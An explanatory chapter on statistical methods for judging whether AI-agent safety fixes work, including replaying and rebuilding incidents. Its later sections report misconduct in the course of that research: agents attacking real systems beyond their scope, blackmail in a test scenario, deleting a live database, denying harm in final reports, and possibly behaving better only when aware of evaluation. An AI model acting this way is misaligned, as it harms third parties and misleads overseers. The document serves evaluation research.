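For the counts of nine and three, the likelihood ratio in favour of a halving was 3.9. To be 95% sure of the halving, a reader needs posterior odds of 19 to 1, which requires prior odds of 4.8 to 1, or a probability of 83%. That calculation ignores regression to the mean. If the deployment belongs to the group of six described above, with a spread of 2, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.3 and the required prior rises to 89%. The memo could then say: "These results make a halving 95% likely only for readers who already thought it 89% likely, if the alternative is no effect." Readers can compare that figure with their own opinion without accepting the team's.

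### When one system really is worse

The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide the one system that is truly worse. Suppose the worst of the six deployments has a true average of nine failures a month, and the company investigates any deployment whose estimated rate reaches eight. If the deployment fails nine times every month, its shrunken estimate is 6.5 after one month and reaches eight only after four months and 36 failures.

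Shrinking estimates of a fix's effect can hide harm in the same way. Road Safety GB's *Deaths and serious injuries down a quarter near speed cameras* reports on an analysis that found fewer collisions near cameras on average, even after correcting for regression to the mean. It also identified 21 sites where collisions had risen enough to justify an investigation. A model that pulled every site's estimate toward the average would have made those rises look smaller. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies whether ending evaluations early changes their results, uses shrinkage to settle comparisons whose own data are inconclusive. This is reasonable if early stopping affects every evaluation in much the same way, but it could hide an evaluation that was affected differently.

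The team can instead assume a group distribution with heavier tails, which allows for an occasional outlier. Suppose 95% of deployments come from the group in the example, and 5% come from a faulty group that averages 12 failures a month, with a standard deviation of 3.5. For a deployment with 20 failures in its first month, the estimate rises from 12 under the original model to 15.6. For one with nine failures, it rises only from 6.5 to 7.0. Heavier tails therefore raise the estimates for extreme outliers much more than for moderately bad deployments. The team also has to guess how common and how severe the faulty group is, because six deployments are too few to estimate either.

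Partial pooling corrects itself when a system has plenty of data, because the system's estimate then stays close to its own observed rate. Common failures, such as badly formatted files, usually provide enough data for this. For severe failures, each system may have one case or none, so its estimate will stay near the group's average for a long time. If the model includes known differences, such as which agents can send money, a risky agent's estimate no longer shrinks toward the average of safe ones. However, estimating how much a difference matters requires several agents of each kind.

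The simplest remedy is to report the raw and shrunk rates together. For the worst deployment, the report would give nine observed failures, a shrunk estimate of 6.5 with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 10.5, and a 19% chance that the true rate is above eight. That 19% chance may justify an investigation even though the estimate is below the threshold. But the interval treats the group's mean and spread as known, and readers can still pick whichever figure suits them.

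The team should therefore decide beforehand what each number is for. The raw count is better for choosing which deployments to investigate, provided that an investigation takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent, while the shrunk rate is better for judging how much a fix helped. Choosing by raw count means the team will sometimes investigate a deployment that was only unlucky. If all six deployments truly averaged four failures a month, at least one would have nine or more failures in about 12% of months.

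## The same records analysed by four methods

The counts below are invented. Eight deployments had equal exposure in two periods. Between the periods, the team gave a safeguard to deployment A because it had the most failures.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures before | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Failures after | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

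A's failures fell from nine to three, while the total for the other seven fell only from 31 to 28. This seems to favour the safeguard, but E, G and H, which had no safeguard, also ended with three failures each.

### What each method gives

A's own counts are again nine and three, so the exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.073 and the estimated fall is 67%.

Fisher's test can include the other deployments by sorting all 71 failures by deployment and period. Of these, 31 came in the later period. If the safeguard did nothing and A's twelve failures were a random draw from the 71, three or fewer of them would fall in the later period 13% of the time. Failures in the other deployments fell by about 10%. If A's had fallen by the same proportion without the safeguard, it would have had 8.1 failures in the later period instead of three, so the estimated reduction is 63%.

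The permutation test compares the change in each deployment's count. A's fall of six is the largest of the eight, followed by E's fall of two, so p = 1/8 = 0.125. The other seven deployments fell by an average of 0.43 failures, so A's expected count without the measure is 8.6.

The amount of shrinkage depends on how much the deployments really differ. The eight earlier counts have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5.14. Luck alone would produce a variance of about 5.00, which leaves only 0.14 for real differences. The group's average therefore gets 97% of the weight, and A's expected count is 5.1. This gives an estimated fall of 41%, but even if the safeguard did nothing, A would have three or fewer failures about 25% of the time. Allowing for the 10% fall elsewhere lowers the expected count to 4.6 and the estimated fall to 35%.

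Synthetic control cannot match the record from before the change, because no donor had more than seven failures in that period and so no weighted average of them can reach nine. The closest match puts all the weight on F, which had seven failures before and six after. This gives an estimated fall of 50%, but Abadie advises against using the standard method when the match is this poor. Subtracting each deployment's own average does not help, because with only one earlier period every possible set of weights then fits perfectly.

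| Method | Expected failures in A without the safeguard | Estimated fall | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact test on A alone | 9.0 | 67% | p = 0.07 |
| Fisher's test against the other seven | 8.1 | 63% | p = 0.13 |
| Permutation test on the change in failures | 8.6 | 65% | p = 0.125 |
| Synthetic control, all weight on F | 6.0 | 50% | None, because the match fails |
| Shrinkage | 5.1 | 41% | 25% chance of three or fewer failures |

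### Why the answers differ

Every row uses the same three failures after the change. The estimates differ because the methods make different assumptions about how many failures A would have had without the change.

The exact test on A alone assumes that A's failure rate would have stayed the same without the safeguard. Fisher's test assumes that it would have changed in the same proportion as the others' rates, and the permutation test assumes that any of the eight deployments was equally likely to get the safeguard. All three therefore treat the nine failures as a fair baseline, which they are not, because the team chose A because of that count.

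If all eight deployments really averaged five failures per period and the safeguard did nothing, A would still show the largest fall 57% of the time, given the earlier counts in the table. The permutation test's p-value of 0.125 is therefore far too low.

Fisher's test and the permutation test give almost the same p-value here by coincidence, so the agreement doesn't confirm either result. The small number of failures limits what Fisher's test can show, while the small number of deployments limits what the permutation test can show.

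Shrinkage is the only method that corrects for the way the team chose A, but it relies on the weak assumption that A belongs with the other seven. How far we should expect a bad count to fall depends on how much the units really differ, and real data can look quite unlike this example. National Academies Press' *Illustrating Regression to the Mean* gives counts of collisions with wildlife on 3,699 one-mile stretches of road in Utah. Seventeen of these had nine crashes each in 1995–97. Over the next three years, with the roads largely unaltered, their total fell from 153 to 112, or from nine to 6.6 each. A useless roadside measure would therefore have seemed to prevent 27% of crashes. The seventeen still remained far above the average of 0.84 crashes per stretch in three years, because most of them really were dangerous.

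Eight deployments are too few to tell whether A is more like those roads or was just unlucky. A rough 95% interval for the standard deviation of the true rates runs from zero to 4.0. If it is 4.0, A's expected count is 8.1 and the safeguard's estimated effect is 63%, close to the results from the methods that ignore regression to the mean.

The later counts give a second estimate of the variance of the true rates. Among the seven unchanged deployments, those with more failures before tended to have more failures after, which luck alone would not produce on average. The covariance between the two periods, 1.5, is an estimate of that variance. Using it instead of 0.14 raises A's expected count to 5.9 and the estimated fall to 49%. This estimate is also very noisy because it comes from only seven deployments. The safeguard may have prevented around 40% to 50% of A's failures, but there is a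 real possibility that it prevented none.

### When matching makes the problem worse

Matching on past results can introduce regression to the mean, so synthetic control would not necessarily have dealt with the problem even if one donor had also had nine failures. Illenberger, Small and Shaw (2019), in *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method*, simulated one changed unit and 40 unchanged ones, where the change had no real effect. The changed unit had a higher true average than the others. To match it, the method gave more weight to unchanged units that had been high by chance, and these fell back afterwards while the changed unit did not. Tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% produced false alarms between 16% and 40% of the time, compared with about 5% when the researchers used the plain average of all the unchanged units.

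The same could happen with F. If A truly averages nine failures while the others average about five, F's seven was probably bad luck, and F should drop back towards five. A synthetic control built from F would then predict too few failures for A and hide much of the safeguard's benefit. If A was just unlucky, both should drop back to about five, and F would be a reasonable comparison. The team doesn't know whether A is truly worse, so it can't tell whether the match is misleading.

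Illenberger and colleagues propose subtracting the expected regression to the mean from the estimate. In simulations, this brought the false alarm rate back to 5% when results were normally distributed, but the rate rose to up to 12% when extreme results were more common. The correction also requires the units' true averages and the correlation between periods, which can't be determined from one earlier period.

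### If the team had picked A at random

If the team had chosen A by lot and the counts were the same, the permutation test would benefit the most. Each deployment would have had the same chance of getting the safeguard, so p = 1/8 would be valid, though it would still be the lowest p-value the test could give.

However, the draw happened to pick the deployment with the most failures. The test's false-alarm rate is right on average over all eight possible draws, but not for this one. The 57% figure still applies to a team that has seen the earlier counts. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to judge a test over all possible draws or only over draws with the same imbalance. Alvarez and colleagues point out that some imbalance is unavoidable with one changed unit, since a single deployment can't be both large and small, or both busy and quiet.

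The team can reduce the distortion by ranking the deployments by how far each one's later count fell below its own shrunk estimate. A had 2.1 fewer failures than expected, E had 2.0 fewer, and H and G each had about 1.9 or 2.0 fewer. A still comes first and p is still 1/8, but A's lead over an unprotected deployment is now about a tenth of a failure. Ranking by the later count alone puts A in a four-way tie at three failures, so p is 4/8.

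The shrinkage estimate is the same whether the team picked the highest of the eight earlier counts on purpose or by lot, because it already uses all eight. The reason for picking A would matter if it came from outside the counts, such as a known flaw in A's tools, because the other seven counts would then be a poor guide to A.

### If there had been twice the exposure

If every deployment had twice the exposure in each period and every count doubled, A would have gone from 18 failures to 6.

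| Method | Original counts | All counts doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact test on A alone | p = 0.073 | p = 0.011 |
| Fisher's test against the other seven | p = 0.13 | p = 0.034 |
| Permutation test | p = 0.125 | p = 0.125 |
| Synthetic control | Best match is 7, against A's 9 | Best match is 14, against A's 18 |
| Shrinkage | 41% fall, 25% chance of so few failures | 57% fall, 3% chance of so few failures |

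Larger counts help the exact tests, but their p-values still don't account for how the team picked A. The improvement to shrinkage is more useful. Chance now explains only about half of the variation between deployments, so the estimate for A relies more on A's own record, and the expected count without the safeguard is 14.1. Larger counts don't help the permutation test because there are still only eight deployments.

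In practice, the counts might well not double. If A's nine failures were mostly bad luck, doubling the length of the earlier period would add about five more, giving 14 rather than 18. The extra data is worth collecting because it would show how much of A's bad record was due to luck.

### If there had been a longer history

Suppose instead that the team has records of twelve earlier periods for each deployment. If the "before" counts in the table are averages over all twelve, A really has been the worst deployment for a long time. Shrinkage then puts A's expected count at 8.7 and the estimated fall at 65%. If the safeguard had no effect, A would have three or fewer failures only 3% of the time. If A instead had five failures in each of the first eleven periods and nine in the last, its own average is 5.3 and the fall is 44%. In either case, the longer history resolves most of the disagreement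 between the methods.

Synthetic control needs such a history, but having one may not be enough. A match is possible for a deployment that averages 5.3 failures, which is within the donors' range, but not for one that averages nine. The team could match only the ups and downs in failures rather than the level. However, *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* (Ferman and Pinto, 2019) shows that when the match is imperfect, the estimate is generally biased if the choice of unit is related to hidden causes of the outcome, however long the history. For example, deployment A might have the safeguard because its customers are under a growing attack, and more months of records would not make the other deployments' customers a good substitute.

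A team with twelve periods of records can at least test its comparison in two ways that a team with one period cannot. Abadie describes both checks in a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's income per person, which used a synthetic West Germany made mainly of Austria, the United States and Japan. When the researchers pretended that reunification had happened in 1980, the synthetic version kept tracking the real one through the 1980s, and the gap between them still opened around 1990. They also removed the contributing countries one at a time, and the estimated effect stayed negative every time.

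The German result is also more robust than the one for California's tobacco programme when Spruk allows the changed unit's path to bend relative to its donors. It remains even with more bending than any placebo country showed, although it withstands less if the record used to project the path forward excludes 1990. Two studies with similarly convincing graphs can therefore depend on assumptions of very different strength.

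### Choosing the analysis in advance

A team that ran all four methods on these records could report the 67% fall with p = 0.07 and leave out the 41% fall that chance could easily explain. The reported numbers would be correct, but readers wouldn't know about the omitted result. The team should therefore choose its main analysis before it sees the later counts.

Even a single method leaves researchers room to pick a favourable result. Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, studied how much researchers could gain by trying different sets of matching variables. With seven common sets and 12 periods before the intervention, the chance that at least one set gave a false positive at the 5% level was as high as 14%. With 400 periods it was still about 13%, so a long record does not remove the risk.

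Choosing the analysis that most closely matches past data is unreliable. In the simulations in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), the closeness of the match was a poor guide to bias, and for some methods was unrelated to it. An especially close match sometimes came with a larger bias, probably because the weights had fitted noise.

AI agents make it much easier to try many analyses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four language models run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Each agent received a hypothesis and a precise statement of the quantity to estimate, but chose its own methods. The agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Prompts that encouraged an agent to hunt for supporting results raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, compared with prompts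 that called the hypothesis implausible. The gap appeared even among analyses that passed an AI auditor's check. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible made a much smaller difference.

Human analysts disagree too. Bertran and colleagues cite a project in which 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not. Safety teams can run that many agents far more easily than they can recruit that many groups of statisticians. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the whole range of results with the prompts, and suggest giving several agents the same written plan to see how much they still disagree. A team could run this test on made-up counts before the safeguard goes in, and make any part of the plan that the agents interpret differently more specific.

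For the eight deployments, the team can choose the main analysis in advance fairly easily. It knows that it picked A for its bad count, so it should use shrinkage. It can also calculate the expected count of 5.1 before it installs the safeguard, because the calculation uses only the earlier counts. The plan should state that number, the length of the later period, how the team will adjust for changes in the other deployments, and which other results it will report.

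Writing the plan would also have shown that one later period was too short. With 5.1 failures expected, only a count of zero or one would fall below the 5% threshold. A safeguard that halved A's failure rate would produce a count that low just 28% of the time. With about five later periods, the chance of detecting a halving would exceed 80%.

A team that made no plan cannot correct for that by relying on the largest p-value. Here the exact test, Fisher's test and the permutation test all have the same flaw, so even their largest p-value, 0.13, is too low.

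The next table helps a team choose a method before the data arrive. The numbers of units are rough minimums for a one-sided test at the 5% level, except for shrinkage, where the number depends on how precisely the team needs to estimate the spread between units. Shrinkage can still work with relatively few units. When the Federal Highway Administration planned a set of road-safety evaluations, it expected empirical Bayes, a shrinkage method, to need fewer sites than a conventional before-and-after study with a comparison group.

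| Method | Data needed | Assumption that matters most | Smallest useful number of units | Usual failure | How the failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact test on one unit | Failures and exposure before and after | The rate would have stayed the same | One, with at least five failures | A bad period prompted the change | Failures peaked just before the change |
| Fisher's test with a comparison group | The same, plus counts for unchanged units | All units would have changed in the same proportion | Two | Units move differently, or failures come in clusters | Unchanged units vary more than chance allows |
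| Permutation test | One result per unit | Each unit was equally likely to get the change | 20 if one changed, six if three changed | Somebody chose the unit for its record | The changed unit already stood out beforehand |
| Synthetic control | A long record for the changed unit and its donors | The weighted donors would have kept tracking the changed unit | About 20, or fewer with a very long record | The donors match badly, or match by luck | A gap before the change, or an "effect" at a false earlier date |
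| Bayesian shrinkage | Counts for similar units, even from one period | The changed unit belongs in the same group as the others | About ten, and preferably thirty | The average hides a unit that really is worse | The unit exceeds its shrunk estimate in period after period |

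## Re-running an incident to test its cause and its fix

A single incident gives a team too little to count, but a team that kept a good record can run the model again and get hundreds of trials from it. The team can resume the model from a recorded point, resume it after editing one piece of evidence, or rebuild the whole situation and start over. A rebuilt incident should come with a *matched control*, a copy that lacks only the suspected cause or adds only the proposed fix.

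| Method | What it estimates | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resume from a recorded point | How often the model would do the same thing again from there | Why it does so, or how often it gets to that point |
| Edit one piece of evidence | How much that evidence changes what the model does next | What the model would have done if the evidence had been there from the start |
| Rebuild with a matched control | How much the suspected cause or the fix changes the harm in the rebuilt situation | How often such situations arise in real use |

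### Resuming from a recorded point

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that one transcript is a poor basis for explaining a model's behaviour, because the model could have produced many others from the same prompt. In one of the break-ins by Anthropic's models, for example, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. But when Anthropic resumed the model from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within a hundred actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

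Failures can also be bad luck. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had small models do back-office work for a simulated online shop. After 124 failed first attempts, the models retried each task twice, and the model failed again at least once in only 78 cases. This is regression to the mean within a single task. If an agent fails a task 60% of the time, a re-run after a useless patch will still succeed 40% of the time.

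Canale and Soulis correct for this with a placebo. They restore the shop to its state just before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a better one, and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action:

repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

They kept only failures that the agents rarely recovered from by themselves. Of the 13 models used to propose the new action, the best raised the success rate on 62 of these failures by 51 percentage points. A later action can sometimes undo an earlier mistake, so a repair can succeed at a step that did not cause the failure.

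*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method that searches for the decisive step in an incident by having the agent redo one step and continue from there. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up an order, decides to give a refund it shouldn't, and issues it. Redoing the harmless look-up also changes how often the refund happens, because the agent then makes the refund decision again, so the size of the change can't identify the decisive step. Shah instead picks the last step where redoing it still changes the outcome, with a confidence interval for the change that excludes zero. The answer can depend on the number of re-runs, because more runs can reveal smaller effects at later steps. Shah validated the method only on synthetic examples with known causes.

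Re-running an incident requires restoring its recorded state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same save always agreed, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saves had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and adding it removed every difference. The divergence never changed the final result in this test, which used a fixed script rather than a language model. Still, a team should check a restored run against the original, because comparing two restored copies would have missed the error.

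### Changing one piece of evidence

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames part of an agent's history for a failure to change that part and run the agent again, because reading a finished transcript can't show whether that part caused the failure or merely accompanied it. The researcher can correct an earlier mistake, attribute the same words to a different source, substitute neutral text of the same length, or insert a new error. These edits change only what the agent sees. If the agent has deleted a file, erasing the deletion from its history doesn't bring the file back, so the re-run measures the effect of the record of the deletion, not the full effect of the deletion itself.

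In its experiments of September 2026, Anthropic used such edits to find out why its models had attacked real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for the fictional target of its exercise. The researchers resumed the model from that point with different evidence about the company.

| Evidence added | Any action against the real target | More intrusive actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% | 21% |
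| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The cues about authorisation reduced the attacks, but the cue about realism did not. The model's answers to follow-up questions suggest why. It answered 89% of the time that the company was real, so the business record gave it little new information. But it answered 75% of the time that it had permission, which the notice contradicted.

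Claude Mythos 5 had kept describing the real internet as a simulation, so realism cues had more to change. Just before it committed to its harmful plan, these cues raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without them. A single line stating outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A team that had tried only the weaker cues would have concluded that realism didn't affect this model's behavior.

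The researchers also reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's continued activity made it more likely to keep going. But each extra turn moved the reminder further back in the context, so distance alone might explain some of the decline. Putting neutral text of the same length after the reminder would help separate the two explanations.

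Neutral text is a useful control more generally, because inserting any text can change a model's behavior. When Anthropic started the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, the model backed off in every run. It backed off in 14% of runs when the statement was neutral, and in 5.5% when the researchers added nothing. Some of the difference between those two rates may be chance, but without the neutral version the team would have attributed the whole rise from 5.5% to 100% to what the statement said.

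An artificial edit can also have too little effect. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an executive. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning usually changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. An edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the idea being tested is irrelevant, since the inserted sentence may have been too unlike the model's own to have an effect.

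Removing text has a similar problem, because the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer appeared. Removing statements about self-preservation barely affected the blackmail, even though a reader might have taken them for the motive. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

### Rebuilding the incident

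In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, described in the first section, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs. The two newest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, each did so in about a third, which is within the 12% to 39% range of five other Claude models. The fall from 82% therefore mainly shows that Mythos 5 was unusually bad. This too resembles regression to the mean, since Mythos 5 became the baseline because of its incident. A second set of scenarios, in which a model could finish its task only by crossing the boundary of its test environment, gives better evidence of progress. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none, while the other five models ranged from 26% to 70%.

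Comparing models can't identify which feature of the situation caused the harm, so *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) adds matched controls. Its system, ROGUE-AI, used AI agents to turn public reports into 108 replications of 96 incidents. In one incident, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because development work and the live site shared a database. In the replication, an agent must fix a bug in a project whose tests use the live database, while in the control the tests use a temporary one.

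If H is the *hazard*, the feature that the report blames, its effect on a given model is

τ = Pr(harm | H present) − Pr(harm | H absent)

where the experimenter decides whether H is present. Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid replication:

1. The harm is possible when the hazard is present. A script written to act recklessly has to cause it.
2. The harm needs the hazard. Reckless behaviour in the control has to end without harm.
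3. The two versions differ only in the hazard, which a program checks by comparing their files, tools and prompts.
4. An ordinary attempt at the task leads to the hazard, with no stronger inducement than the report describes.
5. Every element comes from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for missing details.

The first three make the difference in harm rates a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in the replication. The last two determine whether the replication tests the cause given in the report.

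Five models from four companies each ran every version three times. Depending on the model, they caused harm in 18% to 33% of the runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control runs. The second condition largely guarantees the low control rates. In the Replit control, for example, the agent can run the same tests, but the tests can't reach the live data. The comparison therefore shows that the shared database was necessary for the harm, but not that it made the agent more likely to run the tests.

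For each replication, Wang and colleagues pooled the runs of all five models and compared the versions with and without the hazard using a one-sided Fisher's exact test, corrected for the number of tests. Four harmful runs out of 15 with the hazard and none out of 15 without it would give p = 0.0498 before the correction. The test supported the reported cause in 32 replications. Another 23 produced some harm but too little for significance, 51 produced none, and two had no usable control. No harm in 15 runs is still consistent with a harm rate of up to about 20%. Because the runs were pooled, a supported cause may affect only some of the models.

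ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications. The five models did so in 57 (53%). On further attempts, older or weaker models reproduced it in 23 more, and another 16 replications succeeded after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing product detail. The controls received the same changes, so these results can still support a claim about the cause. But they show that someone could eventually reproduce the harm, which is a weaker finding than that it happens readily.

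Rebuilding an incident from a report also involves guesswork. Another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33, but only 6 of the 11 incidents either repeated in both versions or in neither. Running one rebuild more times would not reduce this uncertainty, so an important conclusion should rest on at least two independent rebuilds.

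### Testing a warning

Researchers can use a rebuilt incident to test a fix as well as a cause. Wang and colleagues tried adding a warning after each tool output in the replications where each model had caused harm most often.

| Note after each tool output | Harm rate across the five models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note, as long as the full warning | 83% to 98% |
| The hazard, without its consequence | 58% to 82% |
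| The hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |

In the Replit case, the full warning states that the tests delete the live database. The neutral note rules out the possibility that any interruption would have made the models more careful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, with one harmful run in 40. Restating the relevant rule in the user's message worked less well, leaving the harm rate at 67% to 80%.

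These are best-case results, because whoever wrote the warnings already knew the hazard, while a deployed safeguard would first have to recognise it. The trial also covered only 7 to 11 replications per model, chosen because the model kept failing in them, so the same warning might prevent much less harm across ordinary sessions.

Wang and colleagues then took 208 harmful runs and had the model choose again at its first harmful step, five times without changes and five times under each of several edits. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harmful choices, the 95% intervals didn't overlap, and a neutral note did not do the same. With five repeats on each side, only a change from five harmful choices to none meets that standard, so the method will miss weaker causes. It still found at least one cause in 118 runs. The most common were that the task asked for the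 harmful step and that the agent had not seen the hazard. In another 42 runs, the model saw a warning just before the step and usually went ahead anyway, so better warnings alone probably wouldn't prevent the harm in those runs.

### From the re-runs back to the world

Hundreds of re-runs can make one incident look like a large sample. The percentages in the Opus 4.7 experiment are consistent with 48 runs per condition. If the runs were independent, the fall from 69% to 23% would have a p-value below 0.0001. That is strong evidence about this point in this transcript, but all the runs share the same history. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the design effect would make 48 runs equivalent to about two independent ones for predicting what happens in other transcripts. The incident consisted of four original runs, and repeating the edit in all four would be more useful than another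 thousand re-runs of one. If the rate fell in all four, a permutation test for matched pairs would give p = 1/16, and the four transcripts would still share a prompt and a target.

Testing a new model on an old transcript adds another difficulty, because the new model has to continue from actions it might never have taken. Text from another context can strongly influence what a model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The models gave the action that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the action that matched the prompt only 13% to 17%. Anthropic's results also depended heavily on the transcript. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time at the decisive point of the Mythos 5 incident, but almost never at the corresponding point of the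 internal research model's incident, so testing it on either transcript alone would have been misleading.

Running a new model from the start avoids this, but the model may then correctly conclude that it is in a simulation, which can bias the result in either direction. In Anthropic's rebuilt incident, every harmful run included a statement that the surroundings or the people were fake. If a model does harm only when it correctly believes nobody can get hurt, the raw rate of harm overstates the danger, unless the model also judges real systems to be fake, as Mythos 5 did. Noticing a test can also make a model behave better than it would in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree over whether newer models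 behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated.

The artificiality of a re-run matters less when it is compared with a matched control, because both versions are equally artificial. This is a large part of why re-running an incident gives much better evidence that a cause can produce a harm than that the rate of harm fell in deployment. Showing that the cause can produce the harm takes only one situation in which changing the cause changes the harm. The deployed rate also depends on how often such situations arise, which the team can't estimate from an incident chosen because it went badly.

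Suppose an agent gets into a situation like the incident once in 10,000 sessions and causes harm in 60% of those cases, or six sessions in 100,000. When the team resumes a retrained version from the recorded point, it causes harm only 30% of the time. If nothing else has changed, there will be three harmful sessions in 100,000. But if the new version is more persistent and gets into such situations three times as often, there will be nine. The re-runs would show the same halving in both cases. And if this kind of situation accounts for only a fifth of all severe failures, halving its contribution lowers the total by 10%.

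### Tracing the cause of a single case

Sometimes nobody can re-run the incident, because it involved people, traffic or a system that no longer exists. The team can still look for traces that a suspected cause would have left, which political scientists call *process tracing*. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, describes a *hoop test* as a criterion that an explanation must meet to remain viable. Failing it counts heavily against the explanation. In a *smoking-gun test*, the team looks for evidence that hardly anything except the suspected cause would leave, and finding it counts heavily in favour of that explanation.

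In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) studied how governments tax economic elites and replaced such labels with a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence.

This method suits the Waymo school-bus passings, because judging whether the software update worked depended on knowing what had caused five later passings. If the known fault caused a passing, the car should have stopped first, and the log might show that the software classified the car as blocking the bus just before it drove on. The probabilities below are invented.

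| What the log shows | If the fault caused the passing | If something else did | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car never stopped | 2% | 60% | 1/30 |
| It stopped, with no such classification | 28% | 38% | 0.74 |
| It stopped, with the classification recorded | 70% | 2% | 35 |

Starting from even odds, the probability that the fault was responsible falls to 3% if the car never stopped and rises to 97% if the classification was recorded. It hardly changes if the car stopped without the classification. The classification's likelihood ratio of 35 already includes the evidence from the stop, because the classification can't occur without one. Multiplying it by the stop's own ratio of about 2.5 would count the stop twice.

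Defensible probabilities are hard to find. A team that can re-run something similar can estimate them by counting how often each trace appears with and without the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues report numbers for one kind of trace, an agent's own account of what it did. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Even if its harmless runs never report any harm, a final message that mentions none lowers the odds of harm only to 0.57 times their previous value. If the odds were even before, there is still a 36% chance that the agent did the damage.

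## When a few cases should change a decision

A team often has to act before it knows whether a change made a system safer. The right choice depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much it would cost to prevent. A safeguard is worth adding when

probability of harm × loss that the safeguard would prevent > cost of the safeguard

The left side is the *expected loss* the safeguard removes. The right side includes any harm the safeguard does, such as blocking people who need help.

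### What a 46% probability can justify

Suppose an agent failed once in the month before an update and four times in the month after it, with equal exposure. If the update did nothing, four or more of the five failures would fall in the later month 19% of the time, so the rise is far from statistically significant. But this exact split is about twice as likely if the update doubled the failure rate (33%) as if it did nothing (16%).

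Suppose also that past updates suggested a 30% chance that this one would double the failure rate. The prior odds are 0.43, the evidence doubles them to 0.86, and the probability becomes 46%. A doubled failure rate would cost $500,000 over the next ten months. The team can require a person to confirm risky actions, which costs $20,000 and prevents 80% of the loss, or withdraw the update, which costs $200,000 and prevents all of it.

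| Choice | Expected total cost at 30% | Expected total cost at 46% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $150,000 | $231,000 |
| Add the confirmation step | $50,000 | $66,000 |
| Withdraw the update | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The confirmation step is the best choice in both columns. It is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 5%, so it was worth adding before anyone saw the five failures. The counts would have had to favour "no effect" by more than eight to one to change that. Even a colleague who started at 5% would now be at 9.5% and should agree to the step.

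New data can change a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold for acting. The evidence matters more if the confirmation step isn't available. Withdrawing the update makes sense only if the probability is above 40%, so the team should keep the update if the probability is 30% and withdraw it if it is 46%.

### The value of waiting

Suppose the team has no confirmation step but can run a month-long test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the update is harmful. A harmful update would cost $50,000 a month, and withdrawing the update now costs $200,000. Testing first and following the result has an expected cost of about $160,000: $95,400 for withdrawals, $18,500 for harm in the month before a justified withdrawal, and $46,200 for harm when the test misses a harmful update. The $40,000 difference is the *value of information*, after subtracting the cost of waiting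 for it.

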